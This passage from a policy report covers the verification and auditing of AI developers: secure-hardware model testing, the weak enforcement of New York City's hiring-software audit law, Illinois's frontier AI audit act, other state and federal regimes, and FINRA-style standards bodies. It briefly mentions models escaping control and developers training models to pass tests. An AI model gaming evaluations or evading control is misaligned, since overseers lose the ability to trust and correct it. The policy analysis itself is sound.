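The auditor tests the model without seeing it or showing the developer the tests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that this protects trade secrets and stops a developer from preparing its model for the tests. This arrangement could ease the developers' objection to outside access. It would also deal with the problem of updates, since even a tiny change to the weights changes the model's fingerprint.

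The method was far from working on a frontier model when Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype. They ran 500 prompts from each of three test sets on a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They had to compress the model to make it fit, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. So the record can prove that the tested model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, which was also about 100 times as fast.

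Schnabl and colleagues expected that AI chips with built-in secure areas could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. In 2025, though, a secure area couldn't span several of these chips, as a very large model requires. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had tried a similar approach on secure AI chips with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute by January 2026, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

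Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware. In the prototype, that was Amazon, which also develops AI models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the secure hardware used and the list of approved fingerprints, which can go out of date. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such hardware, so a certificate would need to lapse when someone discovers a serious flaw.

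In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while people are using them. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use, but they were ready only for use with companies that cooperate. Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. This is a serious gap for a treaty between rival governments, but it matters less when certifying companies that have agreed to an audit.

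Even flawless hardware will sign the result of a poor test, such as one where the auditor's questions are too easy. The log also omits whatever the developer is running on its other machines, so an auditor looking for hidden models still has to account for the company's computing power and talk to its staff.

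## Laws that require AI audits, and proposals for a standards body

An outsider can audit an AI developer only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. New York City has required audits of hiring software, a much simpler kind of AI, since July 2023, so researchers have already been able to study the results.

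### How New York City audits hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool.

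The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The auditor then divides that by the rate of the most-selected group. If that group is white men, at 50%, the "impact ratio" for Hispanic women is:

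40% / 50% = 0.8

The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

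The ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In one of the department's worked examples, with 2,571 applicants, only one group defined by both race and sex has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations, provided they still report its size and selection rate. This exclusion is statistically defensible, but it would remove the only ratio below 0.8 in the example.

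### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody can tell whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and one interview 40%, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and outsiders can't easily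 challenge the employer's account of them.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including that the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. In NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), one auditor similarly described many employers arguing that their tool didn't entirely replace human judgment.

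The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these people had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios.

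Applicants can't treat an employer's silence as a bad sign, because it may have an innocent explanation. Publishing an audit can also cost an employer more than staying silent. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help the plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination case.

Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what the software does, regardless of how employers say they use its results, and collecting all the audits in one place. A city could also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, so an employer would have to sign a false statement to hide a bad audit.

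The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. Nobody knows whether applicants there now face less discrimination, because the bias of the human alternative is also unknown.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

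The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about whether some auditors were independent. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. The department said in testimony published by the City of New York that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed.

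Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. After the review, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. That is a serious gap, because rejected applicants who don't know that software scored their applications have no reason to complain.

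### Who must be audited in Illinois

Illinois avoided New York City's problem by basing coverage mostly on facts that a company can't easily reinterpret. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers". A developer qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning.
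- It and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From January 2027, these developers must also file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so people will notice if a well-known developer is missing. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement is much weaker than a licence, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

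The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

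### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028 each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, responds when a model crosses them, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part.

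An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied with these duties. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The Act limits the audit to Section 10, which covers frameworks and public statements, although some legal summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describe it as covering the whole Act. Auditors don't have to check reporting of serious incidents or protection of whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

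The Act requires developers to set thresholds but doesn't say where. Auditors will therefore check whether developers follow their own rules, much as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. They will also assess internal controls and recommend ways to improve compliance, but the Act doesn't require them to decide whether a threshold is safe.

The attorney general can sue for penalties if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives developers another reason to make vague promises instead of specific ones. But the Act requires developers to publish any material change to a framework, and the reason for it, within 30 days, so the public can see when a developer weakens its framework.

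### Independence, access and secrecy

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have proven competence and employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year. The Act includes none of the main reforms from the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment or independent re-checks. It also doesn't specify whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest.

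Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require auditors to read these materials on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These precautions are sensible for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they could make a thorough audit very slow. The Act doesn't explicitly require auditors to test a model or give them access to its weights. An auditor might argue that it reasonably needs such access, but the developer could disagree.

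Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

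State officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act gives it to them "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The Act does seem to allow for the state having one, because it exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general might be able to obtain an unredacted copy in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the best reason could be in the redacted part. Boeing staff knew about a danger in the 737 MAX that the regulator was unaware of. Giving a few cleared state officials the right to read the full report would make a similar situation less likely with AI.

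The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and no one can block a release because of a bad audit. The smallest developer the Act covers has annual revenue of $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a safeguard would delay a release by a month and cost such a developer $20 million, the fine alone wouldn't deter it from skipping the safeguard, even if it were certain to be caught. The published report may matter more, since customers, insurers and plaintiffs can read it.

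### Are there any auditors to hire?

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Illinois legislators in May 2026 to reject the bill or remove the audit. NetChoice (2026) pointed out that the bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models and nobody certifies the auditors. Developers would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a fine. NetChoice suggested that the state first commission a study of whether qualified auditors and workable standards could exist in time.

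The objection about standards is correct. Two auditors could follow every agreed rule and still disagree about whether the same developer had "substantially complied".

There are several good replies, though. The law firm Cooley, which advises companies on such audits, notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of how very large online platforms manage risks to society. Auditors will also be familiar with much of the work in Illinois, because it concerns procedures and records. The developers that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires it.

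A shortage of auditors is also less likely than it was for US defence contractors, because the Act covers a handful of companies instead of tens of thousands. The main risk is probably that competent auditors will each use a different method. Illinois could reduce that risk by publishing a model audit plan in 2027. If it waited for a complete standard, it could face the same delays as the EU.

NetChoice also criticized the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", because the bill didn't define "unreasonable". The signed Act doesn't include the ban. Removing it made compliance easier to audit, but also removed a risk limit that was outside the developer's control.

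Governor Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for action in Washington. Capitol News Illinois quotes him as saying that without guardrails a "handful of actors" could "evade accountability" and push the costs onto ordinary people. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. The Act lets a developer comply with Illinois law by following a state-approved federal law or guidance instead, but only if that law or guidance also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

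### California discloses, Connecticut experiments

California and New York have similar laws to Illinois but don't require audits. The table uses comparisons by DLA Piper and Levi and colleagues.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
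| **Time limit for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind California's law. If a state acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits, a serious accident may happen first. California therefore lets developers design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify what they say. The evidence can then inform stricter laws.

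This is a sensible way to learn, and it leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet. Its weak point is verification. A state official who reads a developer's framework can compare it with the developer's other statements and with incident reports, but an auditor inside the company can compare it with what staff did. Singer and colleagues accept that the law shouldn't be the last word, and say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer now works for California's emergency services office.)

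Connecticut is trying a different approach, in which the government approves private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI products. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the approach, describes Connecticut's version as voluntary, with the state setting the safety standards and expert-led bodies assessing products against them.

An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) lists the pilot as section 33 of Senate Bill 5, which became law in May 2026 as Public Act No. 26-15. The audit company BABL AI also places the pilot in that law and gives its starting date as 1 July 2027. Fathom's announcement, however, places it in House Bill 5222.

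The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot and may approve up to five organisations as verifiers. A research institute will then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Because the state approves the verifiers, it could presumably drop one that passed everybody. The institute may have trouble measuring the pilot's effect, because the companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones that expect to pass. It could have two verifiers assess the same product independently to learn how much the result depends on the choice of verifier.

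The same law covers hiring software, but it only requires employers to tell people about the software. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut doesn't require the bias audits that New York City requires.

### The federal framework nobody can read

No federal law requires audits of frontier models, but in 2026 the government showed that it could take one off the market. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

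On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order says.

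By early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the government treats every developer alike.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for help with biological weapons could give ideas to people who want to build them, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules, including who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Without published rules, a developer that loses 19 days of sales can't show that it met the requirements, and an administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked.

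### FINRA and the proposals for a national body

Several proposals would give the United States a permanent system. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers certification similar to aviation's. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, under which large developers would hire independent verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees.

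The usual model for an industry-funded body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit that gets much of its income from fees paid by the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms, tests and registers their staff, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules.

FINRA differs from a club like the one behind the White House accord in two ways. First, a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong, so it can't leave when it dislikes a penalty. Second, a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal to it against penalties. This supervision also makes it easier for FINRA to punish firms without violating competition law, which limited how the chemical manufacturers could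 punish one another.

FINRA mostly controls which brokers may do business and how they behave; it doesn't approve each share or fund they sell. An AI body that copied it closely could suspend a careless developer, but would need extra power to block a particular model. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that tried to stop an AI release within days could face the same objection if it acted without government review.

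The table compares the arrangements. The rows for FINRA and aviation describe how those systems work today, and an AI version could differ.

| | Who writes the rules? | Who tests or inspects? | Who pays? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois Act** | The developer, on topics the Act lists | An auditor the developer chooses | The developer | Nobody |
| **Federal framework of 2026** | The government, unpublished | The government | Unpublished | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
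| **Approved verifiers** | The state, in Connecticut's pilot | Private bodies the government approves | The developer hires them, in the federal draft | Nobody, in Connecticut's pilot |
| **FINRA model (Hassabis)** | The body, with a regulator's approval | The body's own staff | Member firms, through fees | The body can suspend a firm, subject to review |
| **Aviation model (Amodei)** | The regulator | The manufacturer and the regulator | The manufacturer for its tests, taxes for most of the regulator's work | The regulator |

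The FINRA model deals best with the problem of auditors depending for payment on the companies they audit, because its fees work much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. Licensed verifiers would be less independent, because a developer could still choose among them, but the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient.

Aviation-style certification is the strictest of these, because a new design can't carry passengers until the regulator approves it. It suits a product that changes slowly and a regulator that can learn from decades of accident investigations, whereas AI changes quickly and its regulators have no such record. A government that had to approve every model would also need many experts, and if it couldn't hire them, it might delegate the work to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing.

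### Who would control the body?

An industry that pays for its own regulator may come to control it. Three or four frontier developers could provide most of an AI standards body's income, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers also employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so the body would have to hire from them, and its staff might hope to return to jobs there.

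FINRA has some protection against industry influence. Its board must have more public members than industry members, and the SEC can reject its rules. An AI standards body could adopt both safeguards, and the law could also set its fees so that a large developer couldn't threaten to withhold its share. These safeguards won't work if the government agency overseeing the body is weak. No federal agency now has the combination of legal powers and experienced staff for AI that the SEC has for securities.

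Even a well-funded body can miss a disaster that falls outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years while he ran an enormous fraud through the firm's investment advisory business, which was outside their authority. An AI body with authority only over released models could similarly miss a disaster involving a model that a developer uses only internally.

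Large developers might also use strict rules to keep out competitors. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is 6% to 12% of revenue for a startup that brings in $5 million, but about 0.1% for a developer that brings in $500 million. The number of brokerage firms that FINRA regulates fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Small firms have long complained about the cost of compliance, but mergers and falling commissions also reduced the number of firms, so the decline doesn't show that the rules drove small firms out.

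Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audit requirement. This protects small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet could train a model as capable as any on the market and still be exempt. A national standards body could instead decide who needs an audit based on what their models can do, and set fees based on revenue. The startup would then undergo the same audit as its larger rivals but pay a lower fee.
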